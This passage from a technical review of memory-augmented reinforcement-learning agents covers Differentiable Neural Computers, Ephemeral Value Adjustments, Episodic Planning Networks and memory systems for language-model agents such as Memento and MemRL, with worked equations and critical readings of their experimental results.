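If three rows have usages of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, their weights are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.005, so nearly all of the new content goes to the least used row.

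The third records the order of writing in a matrix L, where L[i, j] is close to 1 if the controller wrote to row i immediately after row j. If it wrote to rows 2, 5 and 3 in that order, multiplying a weighting focused on row 2 by L moves the focus to row 5, and multiplying again moves it to row 3. Multiplying by the transpose of L moves the focus backwards, which could in principle help an agent retrace its steps.

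On the Underground map, the trained DNC gave the right final station for 98.8% of random seven-step journeys when the question listed the lines to take. One read head followed the links to fetch the instructions in order, while another searched by content for the stations. Planning was much harder than following directions on the stored map, and accuracy was only 55.3% when the network had to find a shortest four-step route itself. In a separate puzzle with movable blocks, the memory held a decision as well as a description of the task. Graves and colleagues could decode the network's first move from its memory when it stored the goal, many steps before it acted.

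Csordás and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness Control*, found a fault in each of the three mechanisms:

- A content search compares the key with the whole row, including the part the controller is trying to find out, which adds noise to the match.
- Freeing a row lowers its usage but leaves its contents in place, so a later search can return outdated material alongside the current entry.
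- The links blur with every write. If each step along them keeps 80% of the weight on the right row, only about a third remains after five steps.

Later work changed the original memory design in three ways: it let the controller mask part of the key, wiped freed rows and sharpened the links. The best combination of these changes cut the average error on a set of question-answering tasks by 43%. Khan and colleagues' agent uses the original design.

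### Joining the planner to the memory

At each step, a Memory Augmented Control Network works as follows:

1. It receives two images the size of the whole grid. One shows the agent's current view in its correct position, with everything else blank, and the other marks the goal.
2. A value iteration module runs K sweeps on these images, which gives a value map based on what is visible now.
3. The DNC's controller receives the value map, some simpler features of the view, and what it read from memory at the previous step. It then writes to the memory and reads from it.
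4. A final layer combines the controller's output with the retrieved material and gives a probability for each action.

The memory comes after the planner, so retrieved memories never change the map on which value iteration runs. When the agent is halfway back along the tunnel, value iteration still assigns higher values to moves toward the blocked end. The controller has to learn to override those values when its memory holds a record of the dead end. Value iteration therefore computes the local plan explicitly, but the larger plan depends on how the controller has learned to use its memory.

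For the grid worlds, the memory had 32 rows of eight numbers, or 256 in all. A 64 by 64 grid has 4,096 squares, so the controller can't copy the map into memory square by square. Khan and colleagues cleared the memory after every run, so the controller can't plan over trajectories from earlier runs.

The network learned to copy an expert, which in the grid worlds was A\*, a search algorithm that finds shortest paths on a complete map. This gave it, like ELMUR, a much easier signal to learn from than a reward on arrival. Ramani describes the training as reinforcement learning, but the original paper reports supervised learning.

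### Grid worlds and tunnels

The first test used new maps with randomly placed obstacles, starting points and goals. The agent saw a patch of seven by seven squares. It failed if it collided with anything or took more than 40, 60 or 80 steps, depending on the size of the map. The table gives success rates.

| Agent | 16 × 16 | 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Iteration Network, no memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |
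| Ordinary convolutional network with DNC | 0.12% | 0% | 0% |
| Planner with LSTM | 88.1% | 73.4% | 64.0% |
| Planner with DNC (the full network) | 96.3% | 85.9% | 78.4% |

Replacing the DNC with an LSTM lowered the success rate by 8 to 14 percentage points, while replacing the planner with ordinary image features reduced it almost to zero. Most of the performance therefore depended on giving value maps to the memory, and the external store added a smaller advantage that grew with map size. The full network's paths were 7% longer than A\*'s on the smallest maps and 47% longer on the largest. The step limit may explain a little of the drop in success on larger maps, because if starts and goals were spread evenly, about one pair in twenty on the largest grid would be more than 80 moves apart even without obstacles.

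In the second test, Khan and colleagues trained the agents on dead-end tunnels 20 units long, then tested them on longer ones. The full network succeeded every time and handled tunnels up to 330 units long. The convolutional network with a DNC succeeded in 12% of runs, because it had learned to turn around after 20 units whether or not it had reached the end. DQN and A3C, which learned from reward alone, never succeeded.

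The memory's contents stayed nearly constant along the tunnel and changed when the agent saw the dead end, left the tunnel, or turned towards the goal. The tunnel's length made no difference because the memory recorded events rather than distance. But the task needs very little memory, since Khan and colleagues say the agent only has to remember that it has entered the tunnel, seen its end, and come out. The version with an LSTM also matched A\*'s path length on tunnels of 32 and 64 units. A much simpler design, the value iteration module with the stitched map described above, also did well at reaching the goal in longer tunnels, though it had no learned memory. So the experiment shows that the agent needs some record of its history, but it doesn't show that the record has to be a DNC.

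### Graphs and a simulated robot

In the third test, the agent moved between the nodes of a random graph and saw only the connections from its current node. It learned by copying a breadth-first search, which explores all nearby nodes before more distant ones.

| Agent | 9 nodes | 16 nodes | 25 nodes | 36 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 12% | 5.2% | 0% | 0% |
| A3C | 10% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Value Iteration Network | 23.4% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
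| Convolutional network with DNC | 81.5% | 63% | 19% | 9.7% |
| Planner with LSTM | 98% | 96.3% | 84.3% | 78% |
| Planner with DNC | 100% | 100% | 95.5% | 89.4% |

Khan and colleagues' graph experiment only partly supports their conclusion that the method extends beyond two-dimensional maps. To use the same convolutions, they folded each node's list of connections into a small image, where neighbouring pixels no longer represent neighbouring places. The repeated convolution is therefore not value iteration on the graph, although it may still produce useful features. The test pairs of nodes were new, but apparently came from the graph used in training. The reliability of the moves is also unclear, because the main text gives a transition probability of 0.8 while the appendix describes moves that always succeed.

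The last test used a simulated wheeled robot with a laser scanner on a 200 by 200 grid. The full network reached the goal in 71.3% of runs, compared with 59.7% for the convolutional network with a DNC and 57.6% for the Value Iteration Network. DQN and A3C again scored zero. All training and testing used the same map, with different starts and goals, so the networks could store the layout in their weights. This probably explains why the Value Iteration Network, which has no memory, did so well here after failing completely in the grid worlds.

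Distant goals are also difficult. The robot's planner ran 40 sweeps, so value could spread only about 40 squares from the goal, a fifth of the map's width. Success fell with distance to the goal but recovered when the researchers enlarged the memory. The robot's memory already had 1,024 rows of 512 numbers.

In all four tests, the agent received its goal's position or label and error-free observations of its surroundings. In the spatial tasks, it also received a grid with its view already placed in the correct position. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't be applied directly to camera images, which don't label nearby squares as free or occupied.

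### Learning from reward on a mobile robot

Khan, Kumar and Ribeiro (2018), in *Learning Sample-Efficient Target Reaching for Mobile Robots*, removed some of these requirements. Their robot learns without copying an expert. It receives 100 laser readings, with no map or information about its position. An encoder turns the readings into a small reward map for the planner. The DNC's output then goes to an actor, which chooses the action, and a critic, which estimates the return.

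The robot earned 1 point for each step it stayed in operation and 500 or 1,000 for reaching the target. It rarely reached the target by chance, so to encourage exploration it also received a small extra reward when it wrongly predicted the next state or reward. The table gives average rewards after 4,000 training episodes in three simulated worlds. The agents without a DNC had an LSTM.

| Agent | Simple circuit | Circuit with a blocked shortcut | Office building |
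|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 34 | 200 | 19 |
| LSTM with exploration reward | 508 | 204 | 30 |
| Planner and DNC | −70 | 116 | 103 |
| Planner and DNC with exploration reward | 462 | 818 | 513 |

On the simple circuit, the LSTM did slightly better and learned faster because it had fewer parameters. The second circuit resembles the tunnel. A bookshelf blocked the short route in 40% of training episodes, so the robot had to try that route first and go back if necessary. Only the full system did well there, although its score of 818 is below the 1,000 points for a single arrival, so it can't have succeeded every time. Without the exploration reward, the planner and memory scored lower than the plain LSTM on both circuits and higher only in the office building. If the robot never finds the target, it can't learn how to reach it, even with a good memory. The scores don't separate the planner's contribution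 from the memory's, because no version had the DNC without the planner.

The researchers then moved the trained agents to a real robot on a course built from furniture and trained them for 30 more episodes. In results averaged over three test episodes, only the full system reached the target.

### Navigation in 2025 and 2026

Trémaux's algorithm, published in 1882, dealt with dead ends long before neural networks existed. *Neuromorphic Navigation in Static and Dynamic Environments with Dual-Timescale Neuron-Astrocyte Memory* (2026) includes it among its comparisons. The explorer marks every passage it walks through, prefers unmarked ones and never enters a passage with two marks. It crosses each passage at most twice and is certain to find any goal it can reach. However, it must recognise passages it has already used, so it would fail under aliasing. The agents in that comparison always observe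 their own position.

*Beyond Specialization* (2026) suggests that a learned memory helps a robot little once a conventional planner supplies the route. Mazes remained the hardest environment for every agent that reacted only to its current laser scan. Adding a recurrent memory raised the success rate by an average of 3.3 percentage points, with most of the gain in mazes. When A\* also gave the agent directions to intermediate goals, the memory added no further benefit. This fits the result with the stitched map, where a record of the surroundings helped most when it was fed into the planner itself.

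Other researchers still try to do without a map. *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier findings that the choice of recurrent network makes little difference to final rewards, and proposes recurrent units designed to retain spatial information. Test environments for such memories are often still small. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses mazes from 9 by 9 to 15 by 15 squares, in which the agent sees a 3 by 3 patch. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) limits the view to 2 by 3 squares and allows up to 6,000 steps in its largest maze.

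A third approach is to guess the unseen part of the map. *Generative-Model Predictive Planning for Navigation in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) trains a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to produce maps for the agent to plan on. A network that makes a single prediction with the smallest average error tends to blur the possibilities, so it shows a passage that is blocked half the time as half blocked. Each sample from the diffusion model shows the passage as either open or blocked, and together the samples approximate a belief state. The paper reports that its agent learned from less experience than an LSTM agent trained by reinforcement learning and navigated more robustly in 2,000 runs on 100 new maps.

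## Ephemeral Value Adjustments and Episodic Planning Networks: planning over retrieved experience

A Memory Augmented Control Network plans using only its current observation, and its controller has to correct that plan using the contents of its memory. An agent can instead plan over the memories themselves. It retrieves stretches of past experience, treats them as a small model of the environment, and works out what they imply about its next action just before it acts.

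Hansen, Sprechmann and colleagues (2018), in *Fast deep reinforcement learning using online adjustments from the past*, added this step to DQN and called the method Ephemeral Value Adjustments (EVA). DQN keeps a replay buffer, a store of past states, actions and rewards. It uses the buffer only for training, and makes about one small correction to the network for each action it takes. More frequent corrections would make the network overfit to the buffer. Hansen and colleagues argue that the buffer therefore often holds information that could improve the agent's decisions but never fully reaches its weights.

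EVA consults the same buffer when the agent acts. It adds a pointer from each record to the step that followed, so that the agent can retrieve a whole trajectory. It also adds the output of the network's second-to-last layer to each record as the key.

### The backup along a retrieved trajectory

Every 20 steps, the agent finds the stored moments most similar to the present one and retrieves the 50 steps that followed each. It then works backwards along each trajectory, passing value from later states to earlier ones, an operation called a backup. At the last state, it takes the network's highest estimate. At every earlier step t, where the agent took action aₜ, it computes

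Q_M(sₜ, a) = rₜ + γV_M(sₜ₊₁) if a = aₜ, and Q_θ(sₜ, a) otherwise

V_M(sₜ) = maxₐ Q_M(sₜ, a)

Q_θ is the network's estimate, and Q_M is the estimate from memory. The record contains the outcome of only one action at each step, so the network supplies the values of the other actions.

The agent keeps the results in a small temporary buffer. To choose an action, it averages the values under the nearest keys in that buffer, five of them in the Atari games, and mixes the average with the network's estimate:

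Q(s, a) = (1 − λ)Q_θ(s, a) + λQ_M(s, a)

Here λ is the weight given to the memory. Hansen and colleagues' equation swaps the two weights, but in their experiments λ = 0 gives an ordinary DQN, as it does here. The adjustment is "ephemeral" because the agent discards it after acting and does not store it in the network's parameters.

Suppose the agent retrieves a three-step trajectory in which it went left each time. The discount factor is 0.9, and the network's highest value estimate for the final state is 4. The calculation starts from the last step.

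| Step | Reward | Network's estimate for left | Network's estimate for right | Backup for left | Value passed back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 + 0.9 × 4.6 = 4.14 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | 5.4 |

If the agent returns to the first state, it would go right based on the network's values alone, because 3 is more than 2. With λ = 0.4, left is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5.4 = 3.36 and right is still worth 3, so the agent goes left.

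A simpler backup would follow only the recorded actions and ignore the alternatives. It would give left a value of 0.9² × 4.6 = 3.73 at the first step, which comes to 2.69 after mixing, so the agent would go right. The full backup favours left because the network's estimate for going right at the second step is 6. If that estimate is too high, the backup passes the error on to the first step.

### When trajectories cross

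Suppose the agent is at A. One stored trajectory runs from A to a junction, turns right and ends with no reward. Another starts at B, reaches the same junction, turns left and earns a reward of 10. The first half of the first trajectory and the second half of the second together form a good route from A. If the network's estimates are all still 0, backing up each trajectory separately gives the move from A to the junction a value of 0. Backing up both together gives it a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, where 0.9 is the discount factor.

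Researchers call this stitching. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as combining segments of different trajectories into trajectories that the data does not contain. The benefit grows quickly with experience. If ten trajectories pass through one junction, the agent can combine any of the ten ways in with any of the ten ways out, which makes 100 routes.

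EVA's standard backup does not stitch. It treats each trajectory separately, so a discovery on one can affect another only after the network has learned it, like the estimate of 6 in the example. Hansen and colleagues also describe a version that does, based on an older method called kernel-based reinforcement learning:

Q_M(s, a) = Σᵢ κ(s, sᵢ)[rᵢ + γ maxₐ′ Q_M(s′ᵢ, a′)]

The sum covers every stored transition that used action a, from a state sᵢ to a state s′ᵢ. The kernel κ compares the state where one transition ends with the states where others begin, and value iteration runs over all the transitions together. The computation grows quadratically with the number of transitions, whereas the standard backup grows linearly.

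Stitching produces wrong values if the trajectories cross only because two states are aliased. In the maze with two identical junctions, the trajectory from B may have passed through the other junction, while turning left at the junction near A earns −10. The joint backup gives the move from A a value of 9, but following the plan yields a discounted return of −9. Both records are accurate, and the error is in linking them. Taking the maximum makes such errors more likely to affect the agent's choice, because the backup follows the branch with the highest estimated value.

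EVA's only protection against this is whatever its encoder happens to distinguish. Hansen and colleagues say that they aim to learn from less data, whereas earlier memory systems were meant to improve the agent's representation of partially observed states.

Using the whole history as the key prevents false crossings but also removes nearly all the true ones. The trajectories from A and B have different histories even when they reach the same junction, so the agent no longer recognises that they meet. *Offline RL with Observation Histories* (2023) notes that naive learning over full histories does not seem to benefit from stitching. A belief state would avoid both problems because it can discard the difference between A and B once that difference no longer matters, while keeping the colour of the light that identifies the junction.

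### Results for Ephemeral Value Adjustments

Hansen and colleagues first tested EVA on a 5-by-13 grid in which the agent had to collect coins in as few steps as possible. They took a DQN that had already trained for 300,000 steps and ran it with and without the adjustments, keeping the weights identical. EVA immediately improved performance, averaged over 200 runs. The benefit stopped growing at about λ = 0.4, which suggests that the values from memory do not generalise well enough on their own.

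When the agent used EVA throughout training with one coin, it needed slightly more than half as much experience to reach its final performance. That version has only about 4,000 states, so nearly all of them fit in the buffer of 50,000 steps. The two-coin version has about 195,000 states. EVA still helped, but the benefit again levelled off at about λ = 0.4.

On 55 Atari games, EVA with λ = 0.4 took 40 million frames to match the final performance of Hansen and colleagues' own DQN, then exceeded it. In a preliminary comparison, EVA learned faster than Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, but finished with a lower score. Double DQN with prioritised replay outperformed both.

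With the simpler backup that ignores alternative actions, EVA did significantly worse than DQN, and learning broke down in several games. The kernel backup, which can stitch trajectories together, did no better than the standard one over 40 million frames. Hansen and colleagues suggest that in nearly deterministic games, it is better to use the outcome that followed an action than to blend it with those of similar cases. Stitching could therefore still help in tasks where good routes are scattered across many runs.

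Hansen and colleagues also gradually lowered λ to zero, and the agent's scores did not fall, so by then the network could act well on its own. Planning over the buffer seems to have helped mostly during learning, by improving decisions and filling the buffer with better experience.

### Storing transitions for new goals

EVA's stored rewards all relate to a single task. If the agent's goal changes, the record of rewards for the old goal is little help, but the record of which street leads to which is still correct. Ritter, who had led the earlier work on saving an LSTM's cell states, built an agent for this situation with Faulkner and colleagues in *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments* (2020). In each run, the agent enters an unfamiliar place and has to reach one goal after another in a limited number of steps.

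The Episodic Planning Network stores transitions rather than value estimates. Each entry combines the previous observation, the action and the observation that followed. The agent clears the store after each run because the next one takes place somewhere else.

At each step, the network attaches the current goal to every entry and then applies self-attention. This operation updates each entry with a weighted average of information from all the entries, and a learned comparison sets the weights. The network repeats the operation several times with the same parameters:

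Bᵢ₊₁ = f(Bᵢ + φ(Bᵢ))

Here B is the set of entries, φ is the self-attention and f is a small network that processes each entry separately. The agent's current location enters the calculation only after the last repetition. Another small network then combines it with each processed entry, keeps the largest value of each feature, and passes the result to the policy.

Suppose the store holds transitions from the station to the square, from the square to the bridge, and from the bridge to the museum, which is the goal. The entry for the bridge contains the goal, so the network can identify the bridge as one step away. In the next repetition, it can use the bridge's entry to assign the square a distance of two, and it can then assign the station a distance of three. Like value iteration, this spreads information outwards from the goal. It can also combine moves that the agent made on different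 errands.

The design makes this procedure possible. Ritter and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning in many different places and did not program the procedure in.

### Symbols and city streets

The first test used a grid of 16 symbols. The agent saw only the symbol at its current location and the symbol it had to reach. Every run used new symbols and lasted 100 steps. Earlier agents learned to search efficiently, but performed no better than an ideal agent that forgot the grid after each goal. The Episodic Planning Network took the shortest routes after reaching a few goals, and nearly matched a hand-written program that explored without repeating itself and planned optimally.

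The second test, One-Shot StreetLearn, used Google Street View images of neighbourhoods with five intersections. The agent saw images of its current view and its goal, and could turn left, turn right or move forward. It averaged 28.7 goals in runs of 200 steps. MERLIN and a similar agent called MRA reached at most 14.5, and an LSTM without an external memory reached 10.0. According to Ritter and colleagues, MERLIN and MRA have everything the new agent has except the planning module, so most of the improvement came from how the agent processed its memories.

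After 10 to 15 goals, the agent took no more steps than the shortest route required. In the last third of each run, it performed 88% as well as a program with a complete map. It did nearly as well in neighbourhoods with seven or nine intersections, despite training only on those with five.

Some features of the test made it easier. Ritter and colleagues removed the locations between intersections, which left a typical neighbourhood with 12 points. The learning curves show the best run from a large search over settings. The test area, which the paper calls a held-out city, was the south-east of Paris. The other three parts of Paris were in the training set, so the agent had seen streets similar to the ones it had to navigate, though not those streets themselves.

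### More repetitions and longer routes

Ritter and colleagues trained versions of the network with one, two and four repetitions, and each increase improved performance. Two repetitions were nearly enough in neighbourhoods with five intersections, but the gap between two and four widened with seven and nine intersections. This is the expected result if each repetition extended how far the agent could plan.

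They also tested whether the network represents distances. They froze a planner trained with four repetitions, filled its memory with every transition in a neighbourhood, and trained separate decoders to predict the distance from a random location to a random goal. After one repetition, the decoder was accurate only near the goal. Each further repetition, up to the sixth, extended the accurate area outwards, even though the planner had trained with only four.

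The decoders show that the network contains something like a map of distances, and the drop in performance with fewer repetitions shows that the agent needs the computation that produces it. However, the only evidence for the fifth and sixth repetitions comes from decoding with a complete memory, which an exploring agent would not have at first.

Planning this way takes a lot of computation because the planner compares every entry with every other. A store of 100 transitions requires 10,000 comparisons per repetition, and a store of 1,000 requires a million. A version that needs less computation, which starts from the 50 most recent entries and looks up the rest, kept 92% of the performance on the grid of symbols.

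In both tests, the agent starts without a map but can generally tell where it is from what it sees. VentureBeat's *DeepMind's AI finds its way around simulated cities* quotes the researchers as saying that "the agent could succeed by planning over observed states". If two street corners looked the same, self-attention could link a transition that ended at one to a transition that began at the other, with the same result as a false crossing in EVA. Ritter and colleagues suggest storing belief states instead of observations, but leave this to future work.

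### Learning when to trust the memory

Unlike EVA, the Model-Based Episodic Memory agent built by Le and colleagues has keys that summarise the whole run and plans only one step ahead, though they name planning over several steps as future work. It also learns how much to rely on the memory:

Q(s, a) = f(τ) · Q_M(s, a) + Q_θ(s, a)

Q_M is the value from memory, Q_θ is a DQN's estimate, and f is a small network that turns the trajectory summary τ into a number between 0 and 1. If Q_M is 8, Q_θ is 3 and f is 0.5, the total is 0.5 × 8 + 3 = 7. The two parts train together, so Q_θ learns to estimate the value that the memory's contribution leaves out.

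When balancing a pole on a cart, the agent relied mostly on the memory at first and gradually shifted to the network. In the Atari game River Raid, the agent scored nearly 7,000 with the learned weight and less than 3,000 with the best fixed weight.

The agent also writes to its memory differently. When a run ends, each new return pulls the values of several neighbouring entries toward it, in proportion to their similarity. Suppose two neighbours have values of 4 and 0 and similarity weights of 0.75 and 0.25. With a writing rate of 0.5, a new return of 8 raises the first to 4 + 0.5 × 4 × 0.75 = 5.5 and the second to 0.5 × 8 × 0.25 = 1. A lucky result has less effect than under Model-Free Episodic Control, which would store 8 and keep it. In 30% of lookups, however, the agent takes the highest neighbouring value instead of the weighted average. Always using the average worked less well in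 a maze test.

Le and colleagues compared the full agent with earlier systems on 25 Atari games after 10 million frames. The table gives human-normalised scores.

| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 83.6% | 16.0% |
| Model-Free Episodic Control | 77.7% | 40.9% |
| Neural Episodic Control | 106.1% | 53.3% |
| EVA | 172.2% | 39.2% |
| ERLAM, another method that uses trajectories | 515.4% | 103.5% |
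| Model-Based Episodic Memory with DQN | 518.2% | 133.4% |

EVA's median is low partly because the test was short. In Hansen and colleagues' Atari setup, the adjustments begin only after 2 million frames, when the replay buffer is full. Le and colleagues took the other agents' scores from earlier papers and ran their own agent only once on most games. The large difference from Neural Episodic Control is probably real, but the small lead over ERLAM on the mean is weak evidence of a real difference.

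### Results on partly observed tasks

The clearest evidence about partial observability comes from a version of Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car with a weak engine has to build up momentum to climb a hill. Half the time, the agent saw its previous state instead of its current one, so a single observation was not enough to determine the car's position. Le and colleagues' agent did better than DQN, Model-Free Episodic Control and Neural Episodic Control.

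The agent learned its trajectory summaries through a training objective that reconstructs earlier steps. When Le and colleagues removed this objective, the agent showed no sign of learning. It also failed when they replaced the objective with predicting the next observation, which is difficult when half of the observations are out of date.

Le and colleagues also tested their agent in a three-dimensional room where it had to collect three or five objects while seeing only what was in front of it. Over 2 million steps, it learned faster than DQN and PPO, a common policy-learning method, while a recurrent version of DQN failed to learn. The experiment does not isolate the benefit of remembering the trajectory. DQN, which saw only the last four frames, did better than the recurrent version, and they did not test their own agent on this task with keys based on the current view alone.

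### Retrieved experience in work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work suggests that a network can plan over stored transitions without value iteration. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a small transformer to choose the best action in a new maze after reading a record of someone else's exploration there. It often headed straight for the reward after a single example. In an open grid, it found shortcuts that were not in the record in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices. But its internal activity matched neither standard value learning nor standard planning with a model. The transformer did part of the calculation while reading the transitions and stored the intermediate results with them to use when it had to act. An agent's ability to find new routes is therefore not enough to identify how it plans.

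The closest recent relative of EVA changes the policy instead of the values. Bagatella, Albaba and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience*, start with a policy that has learned from a fixed dataset to reach many different goals. During a run, their method retrieves stretches of that dataset that begin near the agent's current state. It scores each one for the current goal g by adding the rewards along it to the estimated value of its last state:

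score = Σ γⁱ⁻¹R(sᵢ, g) + γᴴ⁻¹V(s_H | g)

The sum runs from the first state to the one before last, and H is the number of states. The reward is −1 at every step until the agent reaches the goal. Suppose γ is 0.9 and two stretches have three states each. The stretch whose last state has a value of −2 scores −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × (−2) = −3.52, and the one whose last state has a value of −6 scores −6.76. The method keeps the highest-scoring stretches, trains the policy on them for a few steps, lets the policy act for a while, and then restores the original weights and starts again.

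Bagatella and colleagues report significant improvements on simulated navigation and object-handling tasks, and found that spending the same computation on a larger network did not produce the same gains. As in EVA, the method scores each stretch separately, and stitching happens only through the learned value of the stretch's last state. The method assumes that the agent can observe the state, so aliasing could lead the agent to train on experience from the wrong place.

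Other methods make the links between trajectories explicit. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* joins segments in a graph, using a learned measure of how many steps separate two states. *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) searches for intermediate goals during a run without changing the policy. Bagatella and colleagues expect such a search to be more efficient than retraining, but note that it cannot improve how well the policy reaches each intermediate goal.

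Two papers from 2026 use retrieved experience in settings where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings. In *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it*, an agent on a changing grid records whether each adjacent square held food, a barrier or nothing, along with the location and the day. Several simple predictors turn these records into probabilities, and the agent plans with the predictors that have been most accurate so far. Storing records by location keeps squares that look alike from sharing a record, as long as the agent knows where it is, and recording the day helps it allow for changes in the grid.

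*MemTransfer* (2026) tests several ways of giving past demonstrations to a large vision-language model that controls an agent. The episodic version retrieves a demonstration segment that matches the agent's current view, and the model uses it to choose the next action. The model also receives a record of its most recent steps, which might help it detect that a segment comes from the wrong place. But retrieval does not use that record, so two places that look alike can still lead to the same segment.

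## Memento, MemRL and MemQ: value estimates for the memories of language-model agents

A past demonstration can closely match the current situation and still not help the agent. Similarity search cannot detect this because it ignores what happened when the agent used the same demonstration before. Memento (August 2025), MemRL (January 2026) and MemQ (May 2026) are memory systems for language-model agents that can learn from those outcomes. Each can estimate how useful a memory is likely to be, as well as how similar it is to the current situation.

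In Neural Episodic Control, a Q-value predicts the return from an action in the world, such as moving left. In the newer systems, a language model chooses the actions, and its weights stay frozen because retraining is expensive and can erase earlier abilities. The memory entries hold text, such as a plan that worked or a lesson from a failure, and the agent copies the entries it retrieves into the model's prompt. An entry's Q-value predicts the reward the agent will get if the model attempts the current task with that text in its prompt. The record of a failed attempt can therefore have a high Q-value if it helps the model avoid the same mistake.

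### The memory-based decision process

*Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent with a memory-based Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ, M). The first five elements are those of an ordinary Markov decision process, with P for the transition probabilities, and M is the set of possible memories. Each memory is a finite list of cases (s, a, r), which record a past state, the agent's action in it and the reward that followed. States and actions are text.

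At each step, the agent retrieves a case c from its current memory M with probability μ(c | s, M). The language model reads the case together with the current state and produces action a with probability p(a | s, c). The agent receives a reward and adds the new state, action and reward to its memory. Its overall policy is an average over the cases it might have retrieved:

π(a | s, M) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c)

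Suppose the memory holds two cases. The model writes a good plan 90% of the time after reading one and 40% of the time after reading the other. If the agent retrieves the better case with probability 0.7, it writes a good plan with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. If it always retrieved the better case, that would rise to 0.9. Since p, the model's probability of writing a good plan after reading a given case, never changes, the agent can improve only by adding cases or by choosing among them better.

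For the retrieval policy μ, picking a case is the action, and whatever the language model does with it is part of the environment. Q(s, M, c) is the expected return from retrieving case c in state s. Zhou and colleagues also reward variety in retrieval, so the optimal policy favours cases with high Q-values without always taking the best one:

μ\*(c | s, M) = exp(Q(s, M, c)/α) / Σ_c′ exp(Q(s, M, c′)/α)

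The parameter α controls how varied the retrieved cases are. If two cases have values of 0.8 and 0.5, the agent retrieves the higher-valued one 95% of the time when α is 0.1 and 57% of the time when α is 1.

### Memento's kernel and the versions in the experiments

To estimate Q, the agent keeps a second store with a record of every retrieval. Each record holds the state s′ at the time, the case, and an estimate Q′ of the return. The Q-value of case c in a new state s is a weighted average over the earlier occasions on which the agent retrieved that same case:

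Q(s, M, c) = Σ k(s, s′)Q′ / Σ k(s, s′)

Zhou and colleagues take this formula from Neural Episodic Control, but keep a separate set of records for each case rather than for each action. Their kernel k is a network with adjustable parameters instead of a fixed function of distance.

For example, suppose the agent has twice retrieved a case about a web server that would not start. The case helped once (Q′ = 1) and failed once (Q′ = 0), and the kernel gives the two occasions values of 3 and 1. The estimate is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. If the case now helps again, the target is 1, and training raises the kernel's value for the occasion when the case helped and lowers it for the other. The kernel learns which past situations resemble the present one in ways that affect the outcome.

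The kernel is the differentiable part of this design. Corrections do not pass through the language model or change the stored text. A new case has no estimate at first, because the agent has never retrieved it and the formula has nothing to average.

The agents that Zhou and colleagues tested do not use the kernel. They retrieve cases only for planning, and treat each plan as a single decision that ends in success or failure. With no later steps to account for, a small network can learn to predict success directly from the task and the case. Zhou and colleagues call this the parametric version. Its training minimises

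−r log Q(s, c) − (1 − r) log(1 − Q(s, c))

where r is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the network predicts 0.9, the loss is 0.11 after a success and 2.30 after a failure, so a confident mistake leads to a large correction. The agent retrieves the K cases with the highest Q-values. The network is differentiable, but the selection of the top K is not.

The non-parametric version retrieves the K cases whose task descriptions are most similar to the current one, without using Q-values. These cases include both successes and failures, and the language model has to infer what to learn from them.

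In both versions, a planning model reads the retrieved cases as text, along with the new task. Each case contains an earlier task, the plan for it and whether the plan succeeded. The planning model divides the new task into subtasks, which a second model carries out with tools such as web search. The planning model then reviews the results and makes a new plan if the task is unfinished.

### What Memento's case memory added

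Zhou and colleagues tested Memento on seven question-answering datasets, with GPT-4.1 as the planner and o4-mini carrying out the subtasks. Case memory raised the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the reference answer, from 59.9% to 66.6%. To see how the agent handled unfamiliar questions, they filled its memory with cases from four datasets and tested it on the other three. The memory improved results on those three by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points.

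Retrieving a single case provided most of the benefit. F1 was 59.9% with no cases, 63.6% with one, 64.5% with four and 63.9% with 32. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a small, well-chosen set works best, since more cases also bring in irrelevant material.

The evidence for the learned Q-values is weaker. The table gives accuracy at the start and end of five rounds of learning on the same datasets.

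| Version | Round 1 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No case memory | 78.65% | 84.47% |
| Retrieval by similarity | 79.84% | 84.85% |
| Retrieval by learned Q-value | 80.46% | 85.44% |

Learned Q-values improved on similarity search by only about 0.6 points. Zhou and colleagues present the rise in accuracy over the five rounds as a benefit of accumulating cases, but accuracy rose slightly more without case memory (5.8 points) than with it (5.0 points). Memory's initial lead had roughly halved by the end with Q-values, and had shrunk more with similarity search.

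Memento's absolute scores depend heavily on its language models. Replacing GPT-4.1 with o3 as the planner lowered single-attempt accuracy from 70.9% to 63.0% on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web search and other tools. That drop is about as large as the gains from case memory. The 87.88% that Zhou and colleagues report for GAIA allows three attempts per question. On the seven datasets, Memento also beat several systems trained for web search, but those used a model with 7 billion parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory.

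### MemRL's entries and two-phase retrieval

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, adopt Memento's decision process but attach a single value to each memory. An entry has three parts:

- The intent is a vector computed from the text of the task.
- The experience is the text that the agent can reuse, such as a successful solution or a summary of what happened.
- The utility is a Q-value, which estimates the reward from using the experience on similar tasks.

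Retrieval has two phases. In phase A, the agent discards every memory whose similarity to the new task is below a threshold and keeps the 5 or 10 most similar of the rest. If none pass the threshold, the language model works without any. In phase B, the agent ranks the remaining candidates by

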